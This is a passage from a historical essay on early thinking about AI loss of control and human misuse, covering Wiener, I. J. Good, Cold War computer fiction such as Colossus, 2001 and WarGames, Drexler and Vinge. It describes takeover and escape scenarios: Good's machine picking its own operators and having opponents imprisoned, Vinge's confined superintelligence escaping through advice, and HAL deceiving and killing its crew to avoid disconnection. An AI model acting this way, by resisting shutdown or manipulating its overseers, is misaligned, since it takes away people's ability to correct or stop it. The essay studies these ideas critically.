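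This complicates the question of whether the person in charge could have stopped the machine. An official who could overrule it, but lets it decide so that nobody can blame him, has not lost control and remains responsible for what follows. But if the machine then acts too quickly for him to change his mind, he does lose control, partly because he wanted to avoid blame. Human misuse helps cause the loss of control here, as it does in the story of the general who removed his machine's safety checks.

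In Wiener's 1960 paper, the wrong rules for a war game could have been an honest mistake. *God and Golem, Inc.* explains why people might choose such rules. Nobody has experienced a war in which both sides use nuclear weapons, so every estimate of the damage is a guess, and people who guess low can present themselves as patriots. If nuclear war is simply self-destruction, generals and admirals lose much of their purpose and missile companies lose an ideal market. Wiener therefore expects many people programming the machine to repeat the mistake of the parents in "The Monkey's Paw", who wish for £200 without specifying that their son should survive.

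This is Wiener's best reason for treating the two dangers together. Self-interested people define victory badly, and the machine then pursues victory as they defined it, with results that would destroy them too. Few of these people need to be malicious. Generals who want to keep their jobs and companies that want to sell missiles are responding to ordinary incentives, so Wiener's account of how people come to define victory badly is also an early description of structural risk.

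The remedies in the book mostly concern control. Wiener wants to keep a human inside the feedback loop because people usually get what they want by checking their progress and turning back before it is too late. He would hate to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle that let him take over. He recommends that an expert linguist check the work of translation machines and that doctors complete any diagnosis a machine begins. He has less faith in "failsafe" devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly, such as a pump that empties itself instead of exploding. These devices work against dangers the designer already understands but do little against others.

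None of this would restrain an official who wanted a nuclear war, because he could keep his hand on the handle and never use it. Wiener came closer to that problem in a February 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, *Machines Smarter Than Men?* He said that people need systems to tell them what would happen if they pushed the button and, above all, when not to push it. That advice could help a leader who meant to avoid war, but an aggressive one could ignore it.

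In the same interview, Wiener insists that people would be to blame for any takeover by machines. If humans turn out to be less intelligent than their machines, he says, that will be "suicide" rather than assassination. He answers "If we let them" when asked whether machines could declare war and doom mankind.

### Had Wiener changed his mind, or had the machines changed?

The main idea of Wiener's 1960 paper was that machines may follow orders too literally. He had this worry before he replied to Dubarle. He retold "The Monkey's Paw" in *The Machine Age* (1949), an essay that *The New York Times* commissioned but never printed, and that a scholar found in the MIT archives in 2012. Freethink quotes his prediction there that machines would do what people asked, which might differ from what people ought to have asked.

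Wiener also consistently blamed people. In the older paper that Samuel reviewed, from 1952, he wrote that the machine's dangers did not come from "an independent will" but from "our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel quotes this as a sign of how calm Wiener had once been, but Wiener could have said the same in the 1964 interview, when he was much less calm.

The machines, however, had changed a good deal. The 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings* says that the time has not yet come for a chess machine that learns, but is probably not far off. By the time of the Chicago lecture, a machine had learned to beat its programmer at checkers. In his 1961 preface to the second edition of *Cybernetics*, Wiener wrote that automata "barely forecast" in the first edition had "come into their own". He added that the social dangers he had warned of were now clearly visible.

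Better machines don't fully explain why Wiener changed his mind. In 1954, he dismissed the idea of a machine takeover because computers had no purposes of their own and couldn't cope with the complexity of human life, and he advised readers not to take Butler's foresight too seriously. Computers still had both limitations in 1960, and he expected the brain to stay ahead at some level for a long time, yet he now thought Butler's catastrophe was approaching. He had decided that a machine could escape human control without having a will or equalling the human brain, if it was fast, could learn and had a badly stated goal.

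Wiener probably put loss of control first in 1960 because the new machines gave him a working example of something he had only predicted. The change in his argument explains why a checkers program could alarm him. He still feared the people who owned the machines. The sorcerer he described in 1964 wants power over others as much as Dubarle's state does, but Wiener now warns that sorcery is "a two-edged sword" that will sooner or later harm the sorcerer too.

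## I. J. Good, 1959 to 1970: who should control the machine, and whether anyone can

Wiener thought people would be to blame if machines ever took over, but in 1951 Alan Turing had predicted a takeover without blaming anyone. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) quotes the two BBC radio talks in which Turing discussed the subject. In one, he supposed that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", because they would never die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, he said, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Butler's *Erewhon*. In the other, he suggested that people might keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but would still feel humbled as a species.

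Turing's warning involves no tyrant and no harmful order, so it isn't about human misuse. It only sketches loss of control, since Turing doesn't say that the machines would hurt anyone or that people would try to stop them and fail. Gonçalves reads the talks as satire with a serious point, aimed at intellectuals who might give up independent thought to keep their power. On this reading, Turing looked forward to certain people losing control, and hoped that machines taught by individuals, rather than by corporations or states, would spread power more widely.

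I. J. Good, a British statistician, worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. Barrat writes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that the two also talked about intelligent machines and automatic chess players. Good later gave an account of how machines would get so far ahead, which was missing from Turing's prediction. He also proposed ways of keeping them under control, but he didn't always mean the same thing by "control".

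### The intelligence explosion

In a 1951 book review, quoted on the web page *recursive self-improvement*, Good wrote that a machine would probably surpass a man intellectually once it "could do its own programming". He developed the idea in a lecture at IBM in December 1958. Most of the published version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), concerns the perceptron, a simple artificial neural network. Near the end, Good imagines spending $100 million on a machine capable of designing a better one. An "explosion" would then occur, and people could leave all the problems of science and technology to machines and stop working.

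Good (1965) gave the best-known version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an *ultraintelligent machine*, his term for a superintelligence, as one that can far surpass any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines would design better ones still. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people needed to make.

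Good answered two objections. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television that it was pointless to build a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would not be worth the cost, but thought that doubling the cost would probably produce an ultraintelligent one. The other objection came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job. Good replied that a selfish machine could still improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment.

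A more serious difficulty is that the improvements might shrink. If the first machine's successor were 10 per cent more capable, the next 5 per cent more capable than that, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on, the machines would keep improving forever but never become 25 per cent more capable than the first. Good says that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but his premises don't rule out shrinking gains. They show that a machine would design better than people do, but not how much each generation would gain on the last.

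But the problem of control doesn't depend on the explosion. A machine that far surpassed everyone would be hard to control even if it never designed another. The explosion adds speed. In 1959, Good guessed that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near some critical size, after which the world would go very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore favoured more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, to lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

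Good wrote in the same passage that the explosion could lead to Utopia or to human extermination, depending on how the machines handled it. He thought the important thing would be "to give them the aim of serving human beings". He worried about what the machines would pursue, as Wiener did in his paper of the following year. But Good didn't specify which human beings the machines should serve. A machine that served its owner and one that served humanity would both fit his description, but they would behave very differently if the owner ordered a massacre.

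### One oracle for the United Nations

Good discussed ownership in his 1962 essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He expected intelligent machines to make useful political and economic suggestions if people "motivated" them properly. He thought the machines would need to do this because they would also cause problems. They would bring overpopulation by eliminating disease, and the efficient robots they designed would put people out of work.

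He then proposed that the world should eventually have "only one of these futuristic oracles, under the control of the United Nations", warning that several might come into conflict. "Control" here means ownership by an institution. The proposal would guard against human misuse by preventing any single government from owning the machine, but it includes no method for making the machine obey the United Nations. Good's robots raise a similar problem, since they would take orders from people but their "brains" would probably be inside the main machines.

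In the next paragraph, Good considers what would happen if America and Russia built the first two machines. He imagines the machines meeting at a summit conference, possibly by satellite, where "they will presumably decide to connect themselves together into a single machine". He calls this a possible route to world government and adds, "Oracles of the world unite!"

Good was partly joking, but the joke depends on the machines making the decision. He doesn't mention either government's consent. Without it, each would have paid for a national machine and lost it to a merger it could not prevent. Most governments would call that a loss of control, and the film *Colossus* later showed such a merger leading to disaster. Good welcomes the merger because it would prevent a war. Within a few lines, he goes from wanting an institution to control the machine to hoping the machines will settle matters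 between themselves.

### "Docile enough to tell us"

By the 1965 paper, Good was using "control" to mean the machine's obedience. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction. He was asking whether anyone could control the machine. A United Nations that owned such a machine would need its help to keep it under control as much as a dictator would.

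The condition is close to circular. People would need the machine's advice because they didn't know how to control it, but they could trust the advice only if the machine was already on their side. A hostile machine could recommend safeguards that didn't work. Good may have meant only that a machine could start out docile and, while it remained so, help people prepare for its more powerful successors. That would make sense if people could make the machine docile at first and check that it really was. Good says people would teach the machine through positive and negative reinforcement, much as they teach a child, but he doesn't claim this would make it docile.

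In 1982 Good returned to the idea of asking the machine for help, in a passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes. Philosophers had failed to settle the basic questions of their subject in 2,500 years, and an ethical machine might depend on the answers. He thought one approach might be to build an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems. This approach has the same weakness, because people would have to trust the machine before knowing whether it was ethical.

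Good was unsure whether an ultraintelligent machine would benefit humanity. To estimate its worth, he started from another writer's claim that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. Good suggested valuing the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much, but added that "the sign is uncertain". In his view, the machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or it might make humanity redundant.

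Yet the paper opens with the statement that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine". Barrat thinks Good meant that only better thinking could save people from dangers such as war and the nuclear arms race. If so, Good treated the harm people might do to one another as a reason to risk losing control of a machine. The remedy for the first danger then brings a risk of the second, as it does for the adviser who urges the general to switch on his machine tonight. Barrat points out that people who quote Good's argument almost always leave out both the opening sentence and the condition about docility. Without them, the argument is a prediction about technology, with no mention of either danger.

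### Operators chosen by the machine

In 1970, Good finally described how an institution might own a machine and still fail to control it, in a passage from *Some future social repercussions of computers* that *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes at length. Some people, including Turing, had suggested preventing a takeover by being ready to switch off the machine's power. Good replied that the machine could recommend its own operators, choosing older men, who wouldn't worry about losing their jobs, and suggesting that they be paid well. It could then replace them with robots, have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, have those opponents imprisoned or executed.

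At first the machine in this story only gives advice and disobeys no one, and the people in charge find the advice reasonable and take it. They could have refused at each early stage, but by the time they want to switch the machine off, nobody with access to the switch is willing to do it. The same thing could happen if the machine belonged to the United Nations, which would also have to appoint operators and might also ask the machine whom to choose. Good had therefore found a serious flaw in his own 1962 proposal, although he doesn't mention it in the quoted passage.

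Good concluded that people must watch the "motivation" of the machines, if possible, "just as we should with politicians". The comparison suits a machine that gains power by giving advice and choosing staff. It also shows why the word "control" can easily cover both dangers, since voters who want to control politicians and engineers who want to control a machine are both trying to restrain something powerful. But voters can remove a politician, who needs other people's cooperation to govern, while Good's machine has replaced the people whose cooperation it needed.

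Good hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed "the implications and the safeguards" by 1980, and proposed starting an association to consider them. Muehlhauser (2016) collected Good's forecasts from the original texts. In 1962, Good guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978. In 1965, he thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not by the end of the century, and in 1970 he put it at about 1994, give or take ten years. A discussion finished by 1980 would have come four years before the earliest date in that range.

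Good also compared a machine takeover with human misrule. If machines replaced people and were not conscious, he wrote, the result would be a "zombie world" with a value of zero. He judged this preferable to the many human societies in which most people had lived in misery while a few lived in luxury, because he considered the value of those societies negative. Good limited this judgment to the period of misery, so it doesn't account for the possibility that a miserable society later improves, whereas nobody would be left to improve the zombie world.

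### The case for a single machine

Good had sound reasons for putting ownership first in 1962. America and Russia already had nuclear weapons, while he thought the main problem in artificial intelligence was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He gave one of the talks behind his 1965 paper in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis. Rivalry between states could kill millions of people at any time, and might have become worse if each side had an intelligent machine. A single machine that belonged to neither would at least have ended the contest over such machines. In 1970, Good was still looking for a technical route to peace, and proposed a "press-button peace" based on international cooperation through computers.

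Ending the rivalry could also have made a machine easier to control. *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes a 1966 argument to this effect by a writer named Cade. A government that restricted the information its machine received would get worse advice, but one that lifted the restrictions would effectively surrender the country to the machine's judgment. Cade expected a nation led by such a machine to dominate the others, so every major nation would have to surrender control or submit to one that had. An owner without rivals would not face that choice, and could keep the restrictions, test the machine slowly and leave it switched off when in doubt.

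This is a better argument for United Nations ownership than the one Good gave, and it shows that who owns a machine can affect whether anyone can control it. But United Nations ownership would only give the owner time to work out how to make the machine obey. Good also doesn't explain why the country that built the first machine would give it away. If the United Nations got the machine and could make it obey, whoever ran the United Nations would have the power that Dubarle feared in a world state. If the United Nations couldn't make it obey, there would be no second machine to help resist it.

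Good eventually lost confidence that anyone could manage the rivalry. In 1998, he wrote his own biographical note in the third person for a computing award, and Barrat later obtained a copy from Good's former assistant. In it, Good recalled the opening sentence of his 1965 paper, which he described as his words "during the Cold War", and said he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and wrote, "He thinks we are lemmings." The same rivalry had earlier led him to propose a single machine under the United Nations.

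## Defence computers in fiction, 1966 to 1984

Four years after Good hoped that an American and a Soviet machine would merge and bring peace, the British novelist D. F. Jones published *Colossus* (1966), in which two such machines merge and end the Cold War by threatening to bomb anyone who disobeys. The novel became a Hollywood film in 1970. In *The Closed World*, Edwards (1996) connects the computers in such films with a Cold War habit of treating both human minds and machines as processors of information. Most of these fictional computers belong to a government that fears another government, so the writers had to deal with dangerous people as well as dangerous machines.

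### A deterrent that nobody can switch off

Charles Forbin, the hero of *Colossus*, has designed a computer to run the nuclear defence of the United States of North America from inside the Rocky Mountains. Once it is running, "no human being can touch Colossus", according to a line from the novel quoted in Kirkus Reviews (1967). The government wants this because if the President could switch the machine off, an enemy agent or an official who lost his nerve in a crisis might be able to as well. In the film, the government trusts Colossus because it has "no emotions, knows no fear, no hate, no envy", a description quoted in The Dissolve's *Part Eight*. The President is glad to be rid of the responsibility, but Forbin is uneasy. When a colleague suggests banning *Frankenstein* for scientists, he replies that everyone else should have to read it, according to *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones*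 (Dellinger, 2019).

Colossus soon reports that the Soviet Union has a similar machine, Guardian, and asks for a link to it. Both governments agree, then become alarmed and cut the link. Each machine fires a nuclear missile at the other's country and refuses to shoot down the incoming missile until the link is restored. The leaders restore it, but too late to save thousands of people. The two machines then take over both arsenals, aim them at the rest of the world and order the death of Guardian's creator. When Forbin's allies secretly try to disable the warheads during routine maintenance, Colossus fires a Soviet missile at Los Angeles.

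No person wants the takeover, so it isn't human misuse, though Colossus's own motive is less clear. In a line that Strange Horizons quotes from the film, Colossus declares that its makers built it to prevent war and that it has now done so. On that account it resembles Wiener's monkey's paw, because the order it was given left out its makers' wish to keep governing themselves. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* describes a machine that "develops ambitions of its own". In the closing speech, which TCM's *The Forbin Project* reproduces, Colossus promises to extend itself into "more machines devoted to the wider fields of truth and knowledge". Preventing war would not require that. The film therefore supports both readings, and in both the machine is misaligned and nobody can correct it.

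The government took the risk because it feared other people. It expected a Soviet attack and doubted that human beings would react sensibly to one, so it gave up the power to stop its own machine. The adviser who urges the general to switch on his machine tonight reasons the same way. In Jones's story, handing control to a machine is meant to protect against the danger from people, but it creates the danger from the machine.

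Colossus later uses this reasoning to justify its own rule, telling Forbin that submitting to a machine will hurt human pride less than submitting to other humans would. Forbin's only answer is "Never!" He might have replied that people have overthrown some human tyrants and that the others eventually died.

Jones was kinder to the machine in two sequels, which Dellinger summarises. Forbin and a group of rebels disable Colossus with help from Martians, then learn too late that it had been preparing to defend the Earth against the Martians. The rebels get it working again, and it remains humanity's guardian until people learn enough to guard themselves. An outside threat has again persuaded people to switch on a machine they cannot control, but this time they survive.

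### The merger Good had hoped for

Good's 1962 essay presents the merger as a possible route to world government, and in *Colossus* the merger leads to world government. Jones has the machine promise to end famine, overpopulation and disease.

The two accounts differ in what happens between the machines' first contact and their merger. Colossus and Guardian start with simple mathematics and are soon exchanging theories beyond human knowledge, too quickly for either side to follow. Each government worries that its machine is giving away military secrets, so in their first joint action they agree to break the connection. The attempt fails because the machines control the missiles. In Good's account, neither government tries to take back control of its machine.

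Jones's version is more believable here, because two states that built rival machines out of mutual distrust would hardly let them talk in private. But Good was writing about "oracles", which answered questions and had no weapons of their own. Without its missiles, Colossus could not have forced anyone to restore the link. Forbin sees this too, so he tries to disarm Colossus rather than argue with it or destroy it. The novel is therefore stronger evidence against arming a machine than against letting two machines merge, although by 1970 Good had worked out how a machine that only gave advice might also take over.

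### HAL's secret orders

HAL, the computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), runs a spaceship on its way to Jupiter and has no missiles. It reports a fault in a part that turns out to work perfectly. Two astronauts, David Bowman and Frank Poole, go where HAL can't hear them and discuss disconnecting it, but it reads their lips. It kills Poole and three hibernating crew members and refuses to let Bowman back into the ship. Bowman forces his way in and removes HAL's memory piece by piece. He then learns from a recorded message that the mission's real purpose, known on board only to HAL, is to investigate a sign of intelligent life beyond the Earth.

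Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the screenplay with Kubrick, blamed the secrecy for HAL's behaviour. He suggested this in his novel of *2001* and spelled it out in a sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982). HAL's designers had built it to process information without distorting or concealing anything, but officials ordered it to hide the purpose of the mission from Bowman and Poole. It broke down under the contradiction and decided to get rid of the crew.

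If Clarke is right, the officials share the blame, but the killings still don't count as human misuse, because the officials wanted to keep a secret and the crew's deaths served nobody's purpose. HAL was serving the officials when it deceived the astronauts. That was a minor misuse, and it led to a much worse failure that nobody had ordered. As in the general's story, one danger led to the other.

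The film also makes sense without Clarke's explanation. HAL tells Bowman that the mission is too important for him to endanger, and a machine with that priority would have a reason to resist disconnection whether or not it was keeping a secret. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks takes roughly this view in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019). He describes HAL as having a fixed goal that its passengers know nothing about, and as killing them because it calculates consequences instead of following moral rules. Clarke's explanation suggests that officials should stop giving machines contradictory orders, but on either explanation the crew would have survived if HAL had let them disconnect it.

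### Looking for a person behind the program

The characters in *True Names*, by the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1981), don't know that a machine is attacking them, unlike those in *Colossus* and *2001*. Federal agents arrest Roger Pollack, a novelist who is secretly the hacker Mr. Slippery, and force him to help them find someone called the Mailman. For at least a year, the Mailman has been altering the programs the government uses to allocate resources, suggest laws and plan military strategy. The agents can check only the older departments, where about thirty per cent of the programs show signs of tampering.

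The agents assume the Mailman is a person with an ideology, because he seems to want control rather than money or fame. They admit that a large team of technicians and lawyers would have needed months to make the changes, and that they can't tell who benefits from them. They never consider that the Mailman might not be a person. The Mailman takes a day or two to answer any message. Pollack's fellow hackers had blamed this on cheap equipment, but as the hunt goes on they wonder whether they are dealing with an alien.

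The Mailman turns out to be a program from an abandoned military project. *True Risks*, by the historian Janet Abbate, quotes the ending, which explains that the designers meant the program to live inside larger systems and slowly gain power and awareness, and that it was "only doing what he had been designed to do". The project's managers had noticed the resemblance to *Frankenstein* and dropped the project, but the program kept running. Early in the story, an agent suggests that Pollack could tell his friends that the Mailman is "a government plot", a cover story that is closer to the truth than her own theory.

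The story exposes a weakness in asking whose purpose a machine is serving. A reader who has finished the book can easily answer, but investigators who see only the damage may be unable to. A wrong answer also leads them to the wrong remedy. The government controls hackers by finding out their real names and threatening their freedom and jobs, but a program has no freedom or job to lose.

Defeating the Mailman creates a danger of human dominance. The government has to open its computers to Pollack and his ally Erythrina, who merge their minds with much of the world's computing power and briefly become more powerful than any state. They give up this power when the fight is over, and only their own restraint seems to make them do so. Erythrina then adapts the Mailman's program to preserve her own personality.

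The AI researcher Marvin Minsky wrote an afterword to the novella. He thought the greatest risk would come when "greedy, lazy masterminds" designed programs to make themselves more and more powerful, as Abbate reports. Minsky blames human failings, but not a human wish to do harm. His masterminds want someone else to do their work, much as Domin does in *R.U.R.*

### A game and a war

In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager named David Lightman breaks into the computer of NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, while looking for new computer games. He starts a game of nuclear war with the computer, WOPR, which keeps trying to win after he disconnects. It shows NORAD's officers a Soviet attack that isn't happening, then tries to launch real missiles. The official in charge of WOPR thinks David is working for the Soviets, so the authorities are again looking for a human enemy.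 WOPR finally gives up the war after playing tic-tac-toe against itself and learning that some games have no winner.

In *WarGames*, David breaks into the defence computer WOPR believing he is playing a game, so the film contains an intruder but no human misuse. His intrusion sets off the crisis, which becomes so dangerous because officials have replaced the men in the missile silos with WOPR after some failed to turn their keys in a drill. Lawrence Lasker, who wrote the film with Walter Parkes, recalls in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* that General James Hartinger of NORAD loved its message about not taking humans "out of the loop". By Lasker's account, Hartinger said that the Department of Defense was always pressing him to do that to save time, and that there had been false alarms.

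One of those alarms, in 1979, happened without an intruder. According to Tech Monitor's review of Edwards's book, NORAD's computers reported a missile attack by Soviet submarines, and American defences began preparing to retaliate. Officers then found that somebody had left a training tape on one of the drives.

*The Terminator* (1984) begins after such a machine has won. A soldier from the future explains that a defence computer, Skynet, became intelligent, came to see all people as a threat, "not just the ones on the other side", and started a nuclear war to exterminate them. His brief, second-hand account implies that Skynet's makers had taught it to regard some people as enemies and that it then extended this to everyone. Čapek's robots also learned to kill in human wars before they turned on humanity. The soldier doesn't mention anyone trying to switch Skynet off, but in the sequel,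 *Terminator 2* (1991), a character explains that people did try, and that the attempt provoked the attack.

| Story | Who meant harm | Who could stop the machine | Remedy the story implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Colossus* (1966) | No person; the machine kills to enforce peace | Nobody, because its makers wanted it that way | Keep a way to overrule the machine |
| *2001* (1968) | No person; officials ordered secrecy, not killing | One astronaut, after four deaths | Give no contradictory orders, and keep the off switch within reach |
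| *True Names* (1981) | No person, though the agents look for one | Two hackers with the government's computers | Make sure that an abandoned program has stopped running |
| *WarGames* (1983) | No person; the intruder thinks it is a game | Nobody by command; the machine learns to stop | Keep people in charge of launching missiles |
| *The Terminator* (1984) | The machine | Nobody before the war; an armed resistance after it | Don't let a machine decide when to go to war |

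Nobody in the five stories sets out to cause the catastrophe. The governments own terrible weapons, keep secrets and blackmail citizens, but the disaster always begins when a machine does something they didn't want. None of the stories has an equivalent of Dubarle's well-informed state, which uses an obedient machine to dominate everyone else. This may be partly for dramatic reasons, since an obedient computer is only a tool and the villain would be the tyrant who owned it.

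### Reagan's question and the 1984 directive

*WarGames* opened on 3 June 1983, and President Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David the next evening. In *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, Kaplan (2016) used interviews and documents from the Reagan Library to reconstruct what happened next. At a meeting on arms control the following Wednesday, Reagan described the plot to his advisers and 16 members of Congress. He asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later, Vessey told him that the problem was "much worse than you think".

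"Something like this" could mean a break-in or a computer that starts a war by itself, so the answer to Reagan's question depended on who received it. Kaplan thinks Reagan was asking about break-ins, and Vessey's staff clearly thought so too. But Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was at the screening, told MEL Magazine that Nancy Reagan had asked almost the same question when the film ended. He understood her to be asking about a computer malfunction that nearly caused a nuclear disaster. Weinberg was speaking decades later, and she may have meant something else.

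Vessey passed the question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had worked as an analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Latham knew that the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and reasoned that other countries could do the same to the United States. Kaplan links Latham's answer to the directive NSDD-145, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), which Reagan signed 15 months later, on 17 September 1984.

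NSDD-145 warned that computers and telecommunications were "highly susceptible to interception" and unauthorised access. It said that foreign nations were already exploiting them extensively and that terrorists and criminals could too. It set up a steering group of senior officials and made the director of the NSA responsible for the security of these systems across the government. Its definition of security covers protection from people trying to intercept information or get into a system. The public text, which omits one passage that remains secret, does not mention computers raising false alarms or acting without orders.

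The film may have influenced the directive less than this story suggests. An early draft, the CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), has a cover note dated 7 September 1983. According to the note, a National Security Council staff member had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 policy on protecting telecommunications, and the group had first met on 29 August. The note doesn't mention *WarGames* or Reagan's question, but it says that adding computers had significantly changed the policy's scope and that the NSA's new role was controversial. One would expect the group to add computers if Reagan's question had reached it, so the note is consistent with Kaplan's account but doesn't confirm it.

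The narrow focus on intruders is easier to explain. The government already had an agency that understood break-ins and a policy it could extend to cover them. The film's break-in was also unusually realistic. The screenwriters had checked it with Willis Ware, a RAND Corporation computer scientist who had helped design software for NORAD's real computer and had warned in 1967 that networks were insecure. Ware told them that officers who wanted to work from home at weekends sometimes left a connection open. No expert could have given them similar confirmation that a computer could learn from tic-tac-toe that war is futile.

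NSDD-145 was a policy on computer security, which was also an odd place to decide who should launch missiles, so its omission of the other danger doesn't prove that the government ignored it. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised the screenwriters, told MEL Magazine that the Americans and the Russians put more humans in the loop after Reagan saw the film, but he offered no evidence. Weinberg thought the film had reinforced Reagan's wish to get rid of nuclear weapons, a step that would have dealt with both intruders and faulty computers, but he denied that films had changed Reagan's policies.

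Congressional committees watched clips from *WarGames* while they considered the first federal laws against hacking in 1984, according to Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer whom MEL Magazine interviewed. Congress also worried that the government would misuse its own power. NSDD-145 was meant to prevent misuse by outsiders, but Jack Brooks, a Democratic congressman from Texas, objected that it would let an agency barred from spying on Americans oversee their computers. He got a law passed to override it.

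### Did the films confuse the public?

No survey or audience study from the period seems to have tested whether such films taught people to confuse malicious users with runaway machines. Researchers would have had to ask viewers what they thought had gone wrong in a film, or compare the fears of people who had seen it with those of people who hadn't.

There is some reason to think that the films had an influence. In an article quoted in This Cage Is Worms' *meryl alper on citations and elision* (2016), the media scholar Stephanie Schulte points out that few Americans owned modems in the early 1980s. Most of them therefore learned about computer networks from news reports and films like *WarGames* before they used one. Hack Curio, a website about hacking in popular culture, argues that *WarGames* invited viewers both to enjoy computers and to fear their power. This interpretation of the film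 doesn't establish what viewers believed.

The best-documented viewers were politicians, and they don't seem to have confused human misuse with loss of machine control. After seeing a film about an intruder and a runaway machine, they wrote rules about intruders. They may have overlooked the danger from the machine. They are a poor guide to how the general public reacted, because they had expert advisers and specific bills to pass.

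David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, uses the phrase "the WarGames effect" for films that frighten people into acting on a problem. He told MEL Magazine that many scientists advise on films in the hope of winning public support for their causes. His examples include *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, after which people took the threat of asteroids more seriously. This is evidence that a film can draw attention to a danger, but it can't show whether audiences distinguish human misuse from loss of machine control, because the asteroid threat involves neither.

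Wilks, by contrast, argues that science fiction, and HAL in particular, lies behind the fear of superintelligence that Bostrom later popularized among scholars and businesspeople. His evidence is that both involve a single, very capable machine with a fixed goal that its human companions don't share. But eight years before *2001* reached cinemas, Wiener had described a machine that pursues the wrong goal too fast for anyone to stop it. He had taken the idea from a checkers program and a horror story.

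## Popular futurism from Drexler to Bill Joy, 1986 to 2004

### Machines that copy themselves

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler warned about machines too small to see and too simple to think, unlike the large, clever and well-armed defence computers in novels and films. He expected engineers to develop *assemblers*, molecule-sized machines that would build products by placing atoms and molecules exactly where a design required. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy calls Drexler's idea "molecular nanotechnology" because people now use "nanotechnology" for many existing products, such as carbon nanotubes.

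Assemblers could also build more assemblers. In Drexler's example, a machine takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself, and every copy does the same. After ten hours, 36 doublings would have turned one machine into more than 68 billion. Machines that depended on a tank of chemicals would soon use it up, but Drexler feared replicators that could feed on almost anything. Artificial "bacteria" might spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle quote this passage in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), a technical survey, and cite similar fears from every decade since the 1910s.

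Nanotechnologists came to call this the "gray goo" problem. A laboratory accident would be enough to cause it, without a malicious person or an intelligent machine, and the people responsible could not stop what they had released. This makes gray goo a very simple case of loss of control.

Drexler also feared what governments could do with machines that obeyed them perfectly. A bomb can only destroy a territory, but he thought replicators and AI could help a state seize and run one. Rulers have always needed people to work and fight for them, but a state with replicators and AI might not, and Drexler worried that it would then get rid of its people. He treated this kind of human misuse separately from gray goo.

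Drexler's circle also planned for both accidents and abuse. The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a chapter from a later book that Drexler co-wrote, proposes that ordinary products and the machines that make them should be unable to copy themselves. Researchers could build anything they liked inside a "sealed assembler lab", a microscopic chamber that would let out only information. These rules would prevent accidents, and the clear line between legal and illegal work would make abusers easier to catch. The chapter also warns that governments might abuse both the technology and its regulation. It assumes that somebody will eventually evade the rules and build new weapons, so the rules are mainly a way to gain time to develop defences.

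### Why Vinge thought a superintelligence would escape

A sealed laboratory might hold a mindless replicator, but Vinge (1993) argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, that no such confinement would hold a superintelligence. He used "singularity" to mean the point at which greater-than-human minds begin to drive progress and people can no longer predict what will happen. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

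Drexler had suggested confining superhuman machines physically, or restricting them with rules, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge thought neither method would work. To show why confinement would fail, he asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with little access to outside data, by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. A year of thinking for the prisoners would seem like about half a minute to the masters. Within a few years of their own time, Vinge argued, the prisoners could come up with "helpful advice" that would also happen to set them free.

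Drexler's laboratory lets only information out, which is safe enough if the machine inside can't think, but Vinge's confined machines escape by means of information. Vinge quotes Good's 1965 paper, including its condition that the machine be docile, but complains that Good "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences". By 1970 Good had pursued some of them, including the case of a machine that escaped control by giving advice.

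Thinking faster than its operators would not by itself guarantee that a confined machine could escape. Years of thought are of limited use if the machine knows little about the operators, and they could ignore all its advice. But if they did, they would have no reason to keep it running. The more they rely on what it tells them, the more chances it has to mislead them.

Vinge's argument against rules depends on how people behave. He thinks that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less capable than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous machines. He makes a similar argument against banning the research, because every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantages that a ban "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

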